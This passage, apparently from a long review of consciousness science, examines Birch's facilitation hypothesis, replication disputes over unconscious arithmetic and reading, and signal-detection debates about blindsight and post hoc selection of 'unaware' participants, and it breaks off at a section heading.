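Block uses the term "superblindsighter" for an imagined person with blindsight who has learned to prompt himself instead of waiting for an experimenter to ask. Such a person would know that there is an X in part of the room without seeing it. A thirsty patient with ordinary blindsight does not reach for a glass of water in the blind area, but a superblindsighter who could recognise a glass might.

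Such a person could probably also do much of what Birch looks for. If he knew each time an X appeared, he could learn that a puff of air followed a second later, and notice when the puff began to follow an O instead. Access to the information would be enough for these tasks, and visual experience would add nothing.

The superblindsight case supports only a limited conclusion, for two reasons. First, Block did not claim that any superblindsighter existed, and offered the case only to show that access without experience is conceivable. A superblindsighter may still be impossible in a human brain. If no amount of training ever produced one, that would be some evidence that access and experience depend on the same mechanism in humans. Second, the imagined man lacks only visual experience. He is awake and presumably has conscious thoughts about the X, so his abilities would still be a good sign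 that he was conscious, though a poor sign that he consciously saw the X. To undermine the inference about bees, a critic needs an example of a creature with the abilities but no experience of any kind, which is much harder to model on a patient.

In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*, Cohen and Dennett reject Block's whole approach. They argue that science could not study an experience cut off from attention, memory and decision-making, because no experiment could detect it.

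### The case for a function

Birch argues that experience must affect what people report. An opponent can reply that the brain process underlying the experience causes the report. The argument is stronger for reports about experience itself, such as books about what pain is like. If the painfulness of pain had no influence on those books, their accuracy would seem a remarkable coincidence. An epiphenomenalist has to say that the same brain process reliably produces both the painfulness and the descriptions. This makes the coincidence less remarkable, but it also means that our confidence that we have experiences does not come from the experiences themselves, which many people find very hard to believe.

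The psychologist William James made a related argument against Huxley. Harmful things such as burns mostly hurt, and beneficial things such as food mostly feel good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection could have produced this pattern by favouring animals that disliked being burned. But animals would have survived just as well with burns that felt delightful if feelings do nothing.

In November 2025 *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* published a collection on the evolutionary functions of consciousness. Its editors, Fitch, Allen and Roskies, point out in *The Evolutionary Functions of Consciousness* that finding a function only experience could perform would rule out philosophical zombies, because they would fail at whatever requires experience. A philosophical zombie is an imagined creature that behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing.

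Many proposals concern flexible learning. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg link consciousness to "unlimited associative learning", in which an animal can learn about new combinations of features, connect events separated in time, and revise what it has learned about their value. In *Consciousness* (2025), they suggest that consciousness also brought new goals, since animals began to choose things according to how they perceived and felt about them. These learning abilities overlap with Birch's list, but this doesn't establish that experience makes the learning possible.

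The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Todd Grantham argued that consciousness is probably an adaptation because it unites several senses in a complex way, as the parts of an eye work together to produce sight. Robinson and colleagues reply that an unconscious system might unite the senses, and the unified experience might arise afterwards as a by-product.

Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry propose that experience motivates us. A patient on an intravenous drip can receive the same nutrients as someone eating a meal, but only the person eating enjoys the taste. They argue that people seek such experiences for their own sake, sometimes at great risk, as when someone parachutes off a cliff for the thrill. Feelings might also act as a common currency for comparing things as different as a glass of wine and an embrace.

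To show how much people value experience, they use the philosopher Charles Siewert's example of being offered a large reward to become a zombie who would carry on exactly as before but feel nothing. They think most people would refuse unless accepting would save a loved one's life or do some similar good. The refusal is good evidence that experience matters to us but weak evidence that it affects what we do, because the offer makes sense only if the zombie could carry on the same way without experience.

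In *The value of consciousness* (2025), Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, including Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry, develop the proposal. They suggest that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved as rough signals of how an animal's actions affect its chances of survival and reproduction, which no animal can measure directly. When a person touches a hot stove, the pain comes too late to cause the reflex that pulls her hand away, but it gives her a reason not to touch the stove again. People with pain asymbolia can tell where they are injured but no longer care, and do not try to protect themselves. Moncoucy and colleagues infer from this that the unpleasantness of pain is what motivates us to avoid harm. But this inference has the same problem as the one from the seizures, because the condition typically results from changes in how the brain processes emotional signals, and these changes could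 remove the unpleasantness and the motivation separately.

They accept that the same processes could in principle run without experience, but regard this as merely a logical possibility, or one that would have required a different evolutionary history. That reply is reasonable for humans and their close relatives, but less convincing for an animal whose lineage separated from ours long ago and may have evolved its own way of doing the same things.

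Birch's premise is about learning from stimuli such as tones and arrows, which are not pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, so even proof that consciousness plays a role in motivation would not establish it. Fitch and colleagues summarise an argument by Irina Mikhalevich, the philosopher who wrote *Consciousness at sea* for the collection, that emotional and sensory consciousness may have different origins. One could be an adaptation and the other its by-product. If feelings guide choices but the experience of colour does nothing, a link between conscious vision and rapid learning would need another explanation.

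*Pondering “consciousness”* (2025), a post on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's blog responding to the collection, objects that the contributors mistake correlates of feeling for explanations of it. They describe what organisms can do when they feel something, but not why doing it has to feel like anything. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have explained why experience exists. But Birch wants to know which animals are conscious, and a correlate of consciousness can help with that before anyone has explained consciousness.

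### Whether the inference needs consciousness to be the cause

Even if experience contributes nothing to learning, the brain mechanism behind rapid reversal learning might also produce experience every time it operates. Finding that kind of learning in a chimpanzee would then be good evidence of the mechanism, and therefore good evidence that the chimpanzee was conscious. Similarly, someone who knew that a brickmaker's process made bricks both hard and red could infer from a brick's hardness that it was red, although redness does not make bricks hard.

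The inference can be written as a sum. Let A stand for the abilities, K for the mechanism that produces them in humans, and C for consciousness. If A tells us nothing more about C once we know whether K is present, then

P(C | A) = P(C | K) × P(K | A) + P(C | not K) × P(not K | A).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system with the mechanism has a 95 per cent chance of being conscious and one without it has a 10 per cent chance. In a close relative of ours, the abilities might make the mechanism 90 per cent likely to be present, which makes consciousness about 87 per cent likely. In an animal with a very different brain, the same abilities might make the mechanism only 30 per cent likely, and consciousness about 36 per cent likely. Since the behaviour is identical, the difference comes entirely from how likely it is that the same mechanism produces it.

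This inference works only if the mechanism reliably produces experience. If consciousness is a necessary by-product, it will be present wherever the mechanism is. If it is an accident that spread by chance, the mechanism can exist without it. Robinson and colleagues point out that some people might then lack consciousness while behaving much like everyone else, in which case the abilities would be weak evidence of consciousness even in other people.

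Even if Birch showed that experience itself causes the abilities, this would support inferring consciousness in a very different animal only if nothing else could produce them. Robinson and colleagues distinguish the claim that certain mental processes are impossible without consciousness from the weaker claim that organisms like us need it for them. They compare the weaker claim to the fact that life on Earth uses DNA to reproduce, although something else might reproduce by other means. If consciousness is like DNA in this respect, it causes our abilities, but a creature with a different history might have them without it.

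Shepherd and Bayne reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They reject the assumption that consciousness must do the same thing in every kind of system, just as the same petrol has different effects in different vehicles. A conscious animal might therefore lack some of the abilities that consciousness gives humans, so the absence of those abilities would also be weaker evidence against consciousness in a differently organised brain.

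None of this implies that only brains like ours can be conscious. *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, by the philosophers Owen Flanagan and Thomas Polger, calls it chauvinistic to require the same nervous system for the same experience, since artificial hearts and kidneys are possible and artificial brains may be too. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Birds have no neocortex, the layered tissue that mammals use to combine information, yet they do similar things with differently organised tissue. In *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), Klein and Barron argue that experience results from how mobile animals choose between goals, by converting what they sense, need and remember into a common framework. They think insects do this too. If they are right about which mechanism matters, a bee could share it despite having a very different brain. But the bee's abilities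 may come from something other than experience if experience depends on some finer detail of mammalian cortex.

A simple computer program could record the time of every tone and every puff of air, calculate the usual gap and predict the next puff, all without anything resembling the human mechanism. Its success at this task would be little evidence that it was conscious. Birch maintains that cognitive abilities can be evidence of experience even when researchers know little about the neural mechanisms behind them. This is easiest to accept for animals whose brains resemble ours. For other animals, researchers also need evidence that the abilities arise in a similar way. Birch's masking test might provide it if the abilities fail under the same conditions as ours. To interpret that evidence, researchers have to judge which features of the human mechanism matter for experience, a judgement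 Birch had hoped to postpone.

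## How much people can do with stimuli they are not aware of

Before researchers can look for Birch's cluster in a bee, they have to know which abilities belong to it. They find out by testing what people can still do with stimuli they are not aware of. Suppose people succeed at a task 80 per cent of the time when they see the cue. If they also succeed 80 per cent of the time when a mask hides it, success is no evidence that they saw it, and the human experiments give no reason to treat the same success in a bee as a marker of consciousness. If they succeed only 4 per cent of the time when the cue is hidden, success is twenty times as likely with awareness as without it.

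Abilities that still work when the stimulus is masked can serve as the simpler comparison in Birch's masking test. But if every ability worked just as well without awareness, there would be no cluster and premise 1 would be false.

### "Yes it can" and "definitely maybe"

In *Yes It Can* (2013), the psychologist Ran Hassin argued that unconscious processes can perform every basic high-level function that conscious processes can. He expected this on the general grounds that conscious processing can handle very little at once and that, on some theories, consciousness as we know it evolved fairly recently. He also collected experiments on self-control, goal pursuit, reasoning and the sharing of information within the mind that all seemed to show these functions operating without awareness.

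In *Definitely maybe*, Hesselmann and Moors (2015) replied that Hassin had left out the conflicting evidence. For example, he cited his own work suggesting that subtle exposure to a national flag could change people's political attitudes for months. A multi-laboratory replication of the American version of this work, published after his article, found no such change. Hassin also relied on evidence that people make better complex decisions after a period of "unconscious thought", but other researchers had tested this and found no benefit.

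Many of Hassin's examples would not bear on the facilitation hypothesis even if they were sound. Someone who sees a flag without realising that it has swayed her is unaware of its influence but aware of the flag. Hesselmann and Moors complain that social psychologists have moved from one kind of unawareness to the other. Goldstein and Hassin (2017), in a commentary also titled *Definitely maybe*, answer that hidden stimuli may engage only a small part of what the unconscious mind can do. That is a good reason to study both kinds of unawareness, but only experiments with hidden stimuli can test Birch's hypothesis directly.

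Hassin's principle and Birch's hypothesis could also both be true, since people might be able to solve hidden sums, but less quickly and reliably than visible ones. Even the most striking experiments that favor Hassin's principle found effects of a few hundredths of a second.

### Arithmetic

The best known of these experiments are in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* (2012), by Sklar, Levy and colleagues, including Hassin. They used continuous flash suppression. An equation such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" appeared to one eye for 1.7 or 2 seconds while changing rows of letters shown to the other eye kept it out of awareness. Half a second later a number appeared in plain view, and the participant read it aloud. Someone who had unconsciously solved the equation should be quicker to say "two" than "three".

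People were quicker when the number matched the answer to a subtraction, by an estimated 15 milliseconds, but not when it matched the answer to an addition. The experimenters tested 42 people and based this result on 17 of them, after excluding 21 who did better than chance when questioned about the hidden equations and four who reported some awareness of them. *Regressive research*, a critique of this practice, argues that choosing "unaware" participants after the fact can itself create the appearance of unconscious processing.

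A second experiment, with 30 of 65 people left after exclusions, again found an effect for subtraction only. This is odd, because the subtractions were harder than the additions. Sklar and colleagues suggested that people solved the additions so quickly that the answers had faded by the time the number appeared, but they still found no effect when they shortened the exposure to test this. They did find an effect for addition with simpler sums and a different task. After a hidden "8 + 7 =", people judged whether a visible sum such as "9 + 6 = 15" was correct, and made mistakes on 3.2 per cent of trials when the totals matched and 4.4 per cent when they did not.

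Moors and Hesselmann (2017), in *A critical reexamination of doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, reproduced the published results from the raw data. They then allowed for the possibility that people respond faster to some numbers than to others, and calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are on one hypothesis than on another. For the subtraction trials of the first experiment, the data were only about twice as probable if matching mattered as if it did not. When they analysed addition and subtraction together, the data were about five times as probable if matching did not matter.

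They also looked for the usual pattern in number processing, where a number speeds up responses to nearby numbers more than to distant ones, but did not find it. Finally, they tried to work out from each response time whether the number on that trial had matched the answer, and were right only 51 to 53 per cent of the time. They argue that this counts against the claim that people solved the equations, but the test seems too demanding. Reading a word consciously speeds up responses to related words by only about 25 milliseconds on average, which would also be hard to detect on a single trial. The weak Bayes factors are a more serious problem for Sklar and colleagues.

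A direct replication did little to settle the matter. In 2016 Andrew Karpinski and two colleagues reported from a sample of 94 people that addition worked unconsciously and subtraction did not, the reverse of the original result. According to Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017), Moors and Hesselmann asked for the data and noticed a problem, and Karpinski found that he had divided by the wrong number of trials when averaging the response times. The corrected figures showed no effect for either operation, so he retracted the paper. Karpinski, Briggs and Yale (2019) then published a new version, *A direct replication*, which reports weak evidence of unconscious subtraction, again with 94 people. Because the effect changes with the method of analysis, it is a poor basis for claims about what the mind can do.

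In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller flashed a hidden instruction, either to add or merely to represent, and then a hidden pair of digits such as 2 and 3. When the instruction was to add, people were quicker to recognise a visible 5 as a number. To produce this effect, they would have had to read the instruction unconsciously, keep it in mind and apply it to digits they also could not see. Global workspace theory implies that an unconscious stimulus should not be able to control how the mind processes later ones in this way.

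Tal and Mudrik (2024), in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*, tested this in a registered report, a study whose methods reviewers approve before the researchers collect data. Ric and Muller's key experiment had 32 participants and 14 trials in each condition. Tal and Mudrik ran two experiments with 126 participants each and tripled the number of trials. In the first experiment, people guessed the hidden instruction correctly 50.3 per cent of the time and the hidden digits 50.0 per cent of the time, and the instruction to add did not affect how quickly they recognised the sum. The data were about seven times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one. Tal and Mudrik tested 269 people to get 126 usable participants, but a looser rule that kept 195 of them gave the same result.

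After every trial in that experiment, participants also rated how much they had seen, which might have distracted them. The second experiment dropped the ratings and followed the original procedure more closely. This time people identified the hidden stimuli somewhat better than chance, even when they said they had seen nothing, with 58 per cent accuracy for the instruction and 53 per cent for the digits. Any leftover awareness should have made the effect easier to find, but the effect still did not appear. Earlier researchers had found that instructions can change how people process numbers in this way when everything is visible, so awareness seems to help here.

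Simpler arithmetic may be possible without awareness. Tal and Mudrik cite a 2009 study by Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene in which people could carry out one elementary operation on an unseen digit but could not use the result in a second operation. It is uncertain whether people can recall even memorised facts without awareness. One team reported that a masked "2 × 3" made people quicker to say "six", while Didino, Brandtner and Knops (2022), in *No Influence of Masked Priming on the Multiplication Fact Retrieval*, found that masked stimuli had no influence when people checked the results of multiplications.

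### Sentences and scenes

Sklar and colleagues studied reading by measuring how long hidden sentences took to reach awareness. Participants pressed a key as soon as they saw any part of the text. Nonsensical sentences such as "I ironed coffee" became visible after 939 milliseconds on average, and sensible ones after 959. In a second experiment, with 21 people and sentences like "The bench ate a zebra", the difference was about 50 milliseconds. Unpleasant phrases such as "black eye" also became visible sooner than pleasant ones, although the individual words were neutral. When the sentences were not hidden, people responded equally fast to nonsensical and sensible ones, so Sklar and colleagues inferred that the difference arose before people became aware of the sentences.

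In 2018 Hugh Rabagliati, Alexander Robertson and David Carmel tried to repeat these findings, and consistently found no effect of the meaning of words or phrases on when they reached awareness. They did find effects of visual features, such as word length, and concluded that there was no evidence of any language processing under continuous flash suppression.

A successful replication can still be misleading. People tend to match the made-up word "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bubu" with puffy ones, and one team reported that hidden pictures reached awareness faster when the word printed inside the shape matched it. A preregistered replication found the same effect, a difference of 50 milliseconds. But Rabagliati, Moors and Heyman (2020), two of whom had worked on the replication, pointed out that both studies used only four pictures. "Bubu" reached awareness faster than "kiki" inside both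 shapes, by about 330 milliseconds in the puffy one and 230 in the spiky one. The apparent matching effect is half the difference between those two figures, so it might come from some peculiarity of the pictures. This explanation does not cover the original team's second experiment, which found a small effect with newly learned letters. Rabagliati and colleagues recommend repeating the work with many more pictures.

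Evidence from brain recordings is more mixed. Goldstein and Hassin cite several studies as evidence for unconscious reading. In one, a hidden phrase such as "not bad" changed the brain's response to a following word such as "murder". Mudrik and Deouell describe a more recent experiment in which people were shown either a single word or a short sentence, and then a picture. A masked word affected the brain's response to the picture, but a sentence affected it only when people could see the sentence. This experiment is especially useful for Birch because a simple ability survived masking while a more complex one did not.

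Research on scenes has followed a similar course. In 2011 Mudrik and three colleagues reported that pictures containing an object that did not belong broke through suppression faster than ordinary ones, as though people had unconsciously noticed the mismatch. Tal and Mudrik note that two larger studies, by Moors and colleagues in 2016 and by Natalie Biderman and Mudrik in 2018, failed to replicate findings of this kind. A brain-imaging study used pictures such as a woman drinking from a flower pot. The brain areas that distinguished odd scenes from normal ones when people saw them did not do so when the scenes were hidden. The experiment by Palgi and colleagues with pairs of objects also found no effect.

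The brain can apparently join up edges without awareness. When notched discs are arranged to create the illusory outline of a triangle, the brain's visual areas respond differently to the illusory shape even if the person does not notice it. There is little evidence, however, that the brain can work out how the objects in a scene are related without awareness.

### What survives

The best-supported unconscious effects are much simpler, like the faster responses that followed masked arrows in the experiment by Travers and colleagues. Such effects are called priming when one stimulus speeds up or slows down the response to another. In *Number processing outside awareness?*, Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) describe the usual argument that people must have processed a masked number unconsciously if they cannot identify it when asked directly but it still affects how quickly they respond to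 a visible one. The argument depends on how well the direct question measures awareness.

Mudrik and Deouell find initial support for the unconscious processing of single words and of kinds of object. It is less clear how much of a word's meaning people process unconsciously. In one study, a computer program learned to tell from brain activity whether a masked Spanish word named an animal, but it failed when the same words appeared in Basque, so the brain may have registered the word but not its meaning. In another study, brain activity differed between faces and houses even when people could only guess which they had been shown. The differences were weaker than when people merely said they had seen nothing, and might have reflected the shapes of the pictures.

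Some researchers doubt that unconscious perception exists. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *New methods, old questions*, report a proposal to treat "conscious perception only" as the default view until someone proves otherwise. They also explain why the doubts persist, citing a well-known 1983 study that counted people as unaware if they scored below 60 per cent on a task where chance was 50. Its findings did not hold up under stricter criteria.

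Birch needs some unconscious perception to exist, so this scepticism about unconscious feats helps him only up to a point. If a stimulus that people do not consciously perceive had no effect on them, hiding it would be no different from removing it, and every ability would trivially depend on awareness. It suits him best if simple effects occur without awareness and complex ones mostly do not, which is the pattern most current studies suggest.

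### Learning what to do

Most of these experiments do not help in choosing tests for animals, because they involve reading or arithmetic, which bees do not do. But they undermine the general claim that awareness makes no difference, and they suggest that it matters most when people have to combine several pieces of information flexibly. Birch needs a cluster of abilities that an animal might share with us, so his candidates are forms of learning.

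Instrumental conditioning, or learning which action brings a reward or avoids a loss, is another possibility. Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported in 2008 that people could learn whether to act from symbols they could not see. Lina Skora, Martin Yeomans, Hans Crombag and Ryan Scott tested this again in 2021, found no learning when people were unaware of the symbols, and concluded that instrumental conditioning requires awareness in humans. If they are right, it would be a natural addition to the cluster, since researchers can easily test whether an animal learns to act for a reward.

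However, some forms of instrumental learning need very little neural machinery. The rat spinal cords that learn to avoid a stimulus are also learning from the consequences of what they do, and nobody thinks this shows that they are conscious. In humans, awareness seems to be needed to learn what an arbitrary visual symbol implies about whether to act, so a test on an animal would have to involve that kind of learning. Ideally, another laboratory would confirm the human result first, since it contradicts an earlier finding and rests on a failure to detect learning.

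### What a failure to find an effect can show

The failed replications help the facilitation hypothesis, because each one removes an apparent case of people doing a complex task without awareness. Establishing that people cannot do something without awareness is harder, because the evidence comes from experiments that found no effect, and small experiments often miss real effects.

For example, suppose that a hidden stimulus speeds people up, and that the average benefit is a fifth of the standard deviation between people. An experiment with 17 participants, as many as Sklar and colleagues had left in their first arithmetic experiment, would have about a one in eight chance of detecting this effect. With 126 participants, the chance would be about 60 per cent, and reaching 90 per cent would take about 265. This is not an extreme case, because hidden stimuli usually have weak effects.

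Small samples can lead researchers to miss an unconscious ability, but also to call an ability unconscious when it is not. To show that an ability works unconsciously, researchers must show that participants were unaware of the stimulus, usually by finding no evidence of awareness. In 2016, Miguel Vadillo, Emmanouil Konstantinidis and David Shanks examined this practice in research on how people learn to find a target faster when the same display recurs. Many studies had reported that participants could not recognise the repeated displays, and concluded that they had learned unconsciously. Vadillo and colleagues argued that the samples were often too small to detect the awareness that was there.

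Bayes factors help somewhat, because they can distinguish data that favour no effect from data that are inconclusive. In Tal and Mudrik's first experiment, the Bayes factor favoured no effect by seven to one. But a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expected, and no experiment can rule out an effect that is small enough.

An average of zero might also conceal real effects that differ between people, if a hidden stimulus speeds some up and slows others down. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (2025) tested this by reanalysing 26 null effects from eight studies, including those by Biderman and Mudrik and by Skora and colleagues. It found that differences between people were not hiding unconscious effects. This makes the null results more credible, though it does not rule out effects too small to detect.

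Another explanation is that hiding a stimulus also weakens it. Hesselmann and Moors point out that continuous flash suppression greatly reduces the brain's response to the hidden picture, even in the earliest visual areas, and argue that we should therefore not expect complex processing under suppression. But this also means that a failure to find complex processing is weak evidence that such processing needs consciousness, because the brain may have received too little of the picture to process. Goldstein and Hassin make a related point about masking. For many years, researchers could hide only very brief stimuli, so some of the limits they attributed to unconsciousness may have come from the stimuli being so brief.

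Because Birch claims only facilitation, he does not have to prove that unconscious performance is exactly zero. But researchers do have to test directly whether people do better when they are aware of the stimulus. A common mistake is to conclude that two effects differ because the one with visible stimuli is significant and the one with hidden stimuli is not. Moors and Hesselmann criticised Sklar and colleagues for reasoning this way about subtraction and addition.

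On the other hand, almost everything people do with a masked stimulus is weaker than what they do with a visible one. If any improvement were enough, nearly every ability would belong to the cluster, including simple priming. The abilities worth looking for in animals are those that suffer far more than simple ones when the same procedure hides the stimulus. Few experiments have made that comparison, so any ranking of the candidates is partly a matter of judgement:

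| Ability | What people do without awareness | Evidence that awareness helps |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction to add | No effect in either of Tal and Mudrik's experiments | Strong |
| Solving sums with several steps | At most a tiny effect, which depends on the analysis | Fairly strong |
| Relating objects to each other or to a scene | Early positive results did not replicate | Fairly strong |
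| Understanding phrases and sentences | Failed replications, but some positive brain recordings | Moderate |
| Rapid reversal learning | People did not adjust when masked arrows became misleading | Moderate; the visible arrows also lasted longer |
| Instrumental conditioning with arbitrary symbols | No learning in the 2021 study, against an earlier positive report | Moderate |
| Trace conditioning | Mostly absent in people unaware of how sound and puff are related | Moderate but indirect, since they heard the sound |
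| Learning across the senses | One disputed report of learning | Weak |
| Delay conditioning | Laboratories disagree | Weak |
| Recognising single words and kinds of object | Partly survives, often with weaker brain responses | Some, but of little use as a marker |
| Simple priming, such as by arrows | Survives well | Little |

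## Errors in measuring awareness and in comparing conscious with unconscious trials

To show that awareness helps with a task, an experimenter has to know who was aware of the stimulus and make sure little else differed between the conditions. Both are hard, and some of the resulting errors make people look more capable without awareness than they are, while others make consciousness look more useful than it is.

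### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a faint grating sometimes appears on a screen, and a woman says after each trial whether she saw it. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, assumes that every trial produces some response in her visual system, even when the screen is blank. These responses vary around an average of 0 on blank trials and a somewhat higher average on grating trials, with the same spread in both cases. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion is the level a response must exceed for her to say "seen".

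Let d′ be 1, and let her criterion lie two standard deviations above the blank-trial average. If the responses follow normal distributions, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, then

P("seen" | grating) = 1 − Φ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.16

P("seen" | blank) = 1 − Φ(2) ≈ 0.02.

She therefore denies seeing 84 per cent of the gratings. Now the experimenter shows her two intervals, only one of which contains a grating, and makes her choose. She picks whichever produced the stronger response, so her criterion no longer matters. The difference between the two responses averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, which gives

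P(correct) = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76.

A single weak signal and a cautious rule for reporting it are enough to produce both results, so they do not show that she perceives many of the gratings unconsciously. If she lowered her criterion to 0.5, with no change in her sensitivity, she would report 69 per cent of the gratings and also report one on 31 per cent of the blank trials.

Subjective measures of awareness, such as visibility ratings, depend on a participant's criterion for reporting an experience as well as on their sensitivity. In *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) explain that two people with the same borderline experience may describe it differently. Cautious participants deny experiences they had, which makes unconscious processing look more extensive than it is. Participants who say "seen" too readily leave few trials classed as unconscious.

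Objective measures, such as a forced guess about which way a grating tilts, can separate sensitivity from criterion, but a correct answer might itself come from unconscious processing. Experimenters who insist on chance performance may also weaken the stimulus until it has no effect at all. If the question is too difficult, the measure can underestimate awareness. For example, someone who glimpsed only the eyes of a hidden face might be unable to say whether it was male or female, and so be counted as unaware of it.

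### Whether blindsight is faint conscious vision

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Phillips (2021) applies this model to blindsight, the most famous evidence for perception without awareness. He argues that people with blindsight have weak and unusual visual experiences, which they do not report because their criterion is very cautious. Much of the evidence comes from a patient known as GY, who lost almost all of his left primary visual cortex after a traffic accident at age eight and says he has no vision to his right.

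In 1998, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured GY's response criterion, where 0 is unbiased. It was about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus was present and about 0 when he had to choose which of two intervals contained it. For moving stimuli, his sensitivity was the same in both tasks after they corrected for the √2 advantage expected in forced choice. For stationary stimuli, he did better in forced choice than expected from his yes-or-no answers, as though forced choice could draw on information that was not conscious.

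Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that GY's criterion for stationary stimuli was unstable. If a criterion varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 1 will be measured as 0.71 in the yes-or-no task but still as 1 in the forced-choice task. Phillips accepts this explanation, which requires only one conscious signal.

Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply with an experiment published in 2011 by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli on GY's good side until he could discriminate them only as well as those on his blind side. He reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and 3 per cent on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers for both sides, so he was not generally more cautious about the blind one. But his high bets were a poorer guide to whether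 he was right on the blind side than on the good side.

Phillips answers that people can do equally well by using quite different experiences. A colour-blind driver knows from a traffic light's position that it is red, and stops as reliably as anyone else. GY might likewise rely on some strange appearance that he does not regard as seeing. Michel and Lau object that positing such experiences only to explain the difference in his reports is ad hoc.

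They also question whether a criterion is always a rule for answering. Neurons that respond to elephants occasionally fire when no elephant is present, yet people don't faintly experience an elephant each time. Perhaps a signal has to exceed a perceptual criterion before there is any experience, and brain damage has left GY's criterion too high. Some illusions change what people see but appear in the analysis as a change of criterion, which supports the view that a criterion can be perceptual. The figures of 16 and 76 per cent don't show which kind of criterion is involved, because they fit both a woman who faintly sees most of the gratings but says no and a woman who experiences nothing on most trials.

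GY's reports are hard to attribute to caution alone, but he is one patient, with some damage elsewhere in his brain. The dispute extends to people without brain damage. Michel's *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* (2023) describes the sceptics' view that the evidence for unconscious perception would disappear if people stopped saying "not seen" whenever they were unsure. Phillips's *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis* (2021) defends this position as the default.

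If Phillips is right, experiments with masked arrows and hidden lips compare clear experiences with faint ones, and researchers have not yet tested the facilitation hypothesis against genuinely unconscious perception. The experiments would still show that clearer perception helps. But a bee that lost its abilities when a flower was masked might still be faintly conscious of it.

### Choosing the "unaware" participants afterwards

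Experimenters often test everyone and then analyse only those who scored no better than chance on an awareness test. Suppose that 100 people are all slightly aware of a hidden stimulus, and each can identify it 60 per cent of the time on a test of 20 questions with two possible answers. About 24 of them will get ten or fewer right through bad luck. If partly seeing the stimulus speeds everyone up by 20 milliseconds, it will speed up these 24 too, and the experimenter will report an unconscious effect. With 200 questions, fewer than one of the 100 people would be misclassified on average.

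This is a case of regression to the mean. People who have an extreme score on one imperfect measure tend to be closer to average on another. If r is the correlation between awareness and priming, and z stands for a score in standard deviations from the average, the expected relation is

z(priming) = r × z(awareness).

In *Regressive research*, David Shanks simulated 200 people whose priming averaged 101 milliseconds and correlated with awareness at 0.28. Those who scored zero or less on awareness still averaged 64 milliseconds of priming. A group selected for low awareness scores will therefore often show priming even if none of it is unconscious.

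Awareness tests are often too weak to prevent this. Vadillo and colleagues' review of learning with repeated displays pooled 67 experiments, none of which had found significant awareness on its own. Together they showed a small but clear awareness effect of 0.16 standard deviations. On average, the tests had only about a 20% chance of detecting awareness (their statistical power).

Shanks gives Clark and Squire's eyeblink experiment as an example of the practice, since they used a questionnaire after the conditioning to classify people as unaware. His criticism affects their claim that people can learn delay conditioning without awareness, because some of the "unaware" volunteers may have known more than they reported. It does not explain why unaware volunteers failed at trace conditioning, where any undetected awareness should have helped them. So for Birch, this error mostly casts doubt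 on the evidence for the simpler abilities that he expects to survive masking. It can also hide a real benefit of awareness by making the unaware group look more capable than it is.

Researchers disagree about how large the error usually is. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the mean does not explain away nonconscious processing*, used simulations to argue that Shanks had overestimated the error and that it could not account for the published effects. A reply, *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* (2022), defends Shanks's criticism.

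The most straightforward remedy is a longer awareness test. Another is to use every participant's data. In *The theologian and the black cat in a dark room*, Morey recommends modelling how performance changes over the whole range of awareness, which is more complicated but more informative than looking only at people near zero. Earlier researchers had used a regression line to estimate how much priming would remain at zero awareness, but measurement error affects those estimates too.

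Some experimenters avoid needing an unaware group by looking for a change that strengthens priming while making the stimulus less visible. With some masks, a longer delay between the stimulus and the mask does this. If priming came only from conscious perception, it should weaken as the stimulus becomes harder to see. However, critics have built models in which a single process produces this pattern, and researchers have found it mostly with simple stimuli.

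### Why a larger indirect effect can mislead

Priming experiments pair an indirect task, such as responding to a visible number, with a direct question about a hidden one. As Stockart and colleagues explain, Sascha Meyen and others argued in 2022 that priming combined with chance-level answers to the direct question shows unconscious processing only if responses in the indirect task carry more information about the hidden stimulus than the direct answers do.

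Suppose that people respond 10 milliseconds faster when a hidden number matches a visible one, and that individual response times vary with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds. A computer that guessed from each response time whether the numbers had matched would be right about 52 per cent of the time. If people are also right 52 per cent of the time when asked directly whether the numbers matched, the two tasks show the same sensitivity to the hidden number, and there is no reason to think the speed effect depends on information that people can't report.

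An experiment could easily find significant priming and apparently no awareness, even when people can guess better than chance. In 12 studies that another team reanalysed, the indirect task had about 335 trials per person on average and the awareness test about 82. With these trial numbers and 20 participants who all have the same underlying effects, an experimenter would almost always detect the difference in speed, but would detect better-than-chance guessing in only about a third of experiments.

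Several teams, including Zerweck and colleagues, have put the direct and indirect tasks on the same scale and failed to find greater sensitivity in the indirect one. The effects may have been conscious, or turning response times into right or wrong guesses may discard information and so put the indirect task at a disadvantage. In either case, the low accuracy that Moors and Hesselmann obtained from response times does not by itself refute unconscious arithmetic, because the question is whether people did even worse when asked directly.

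### The stronger signal in conscious trials

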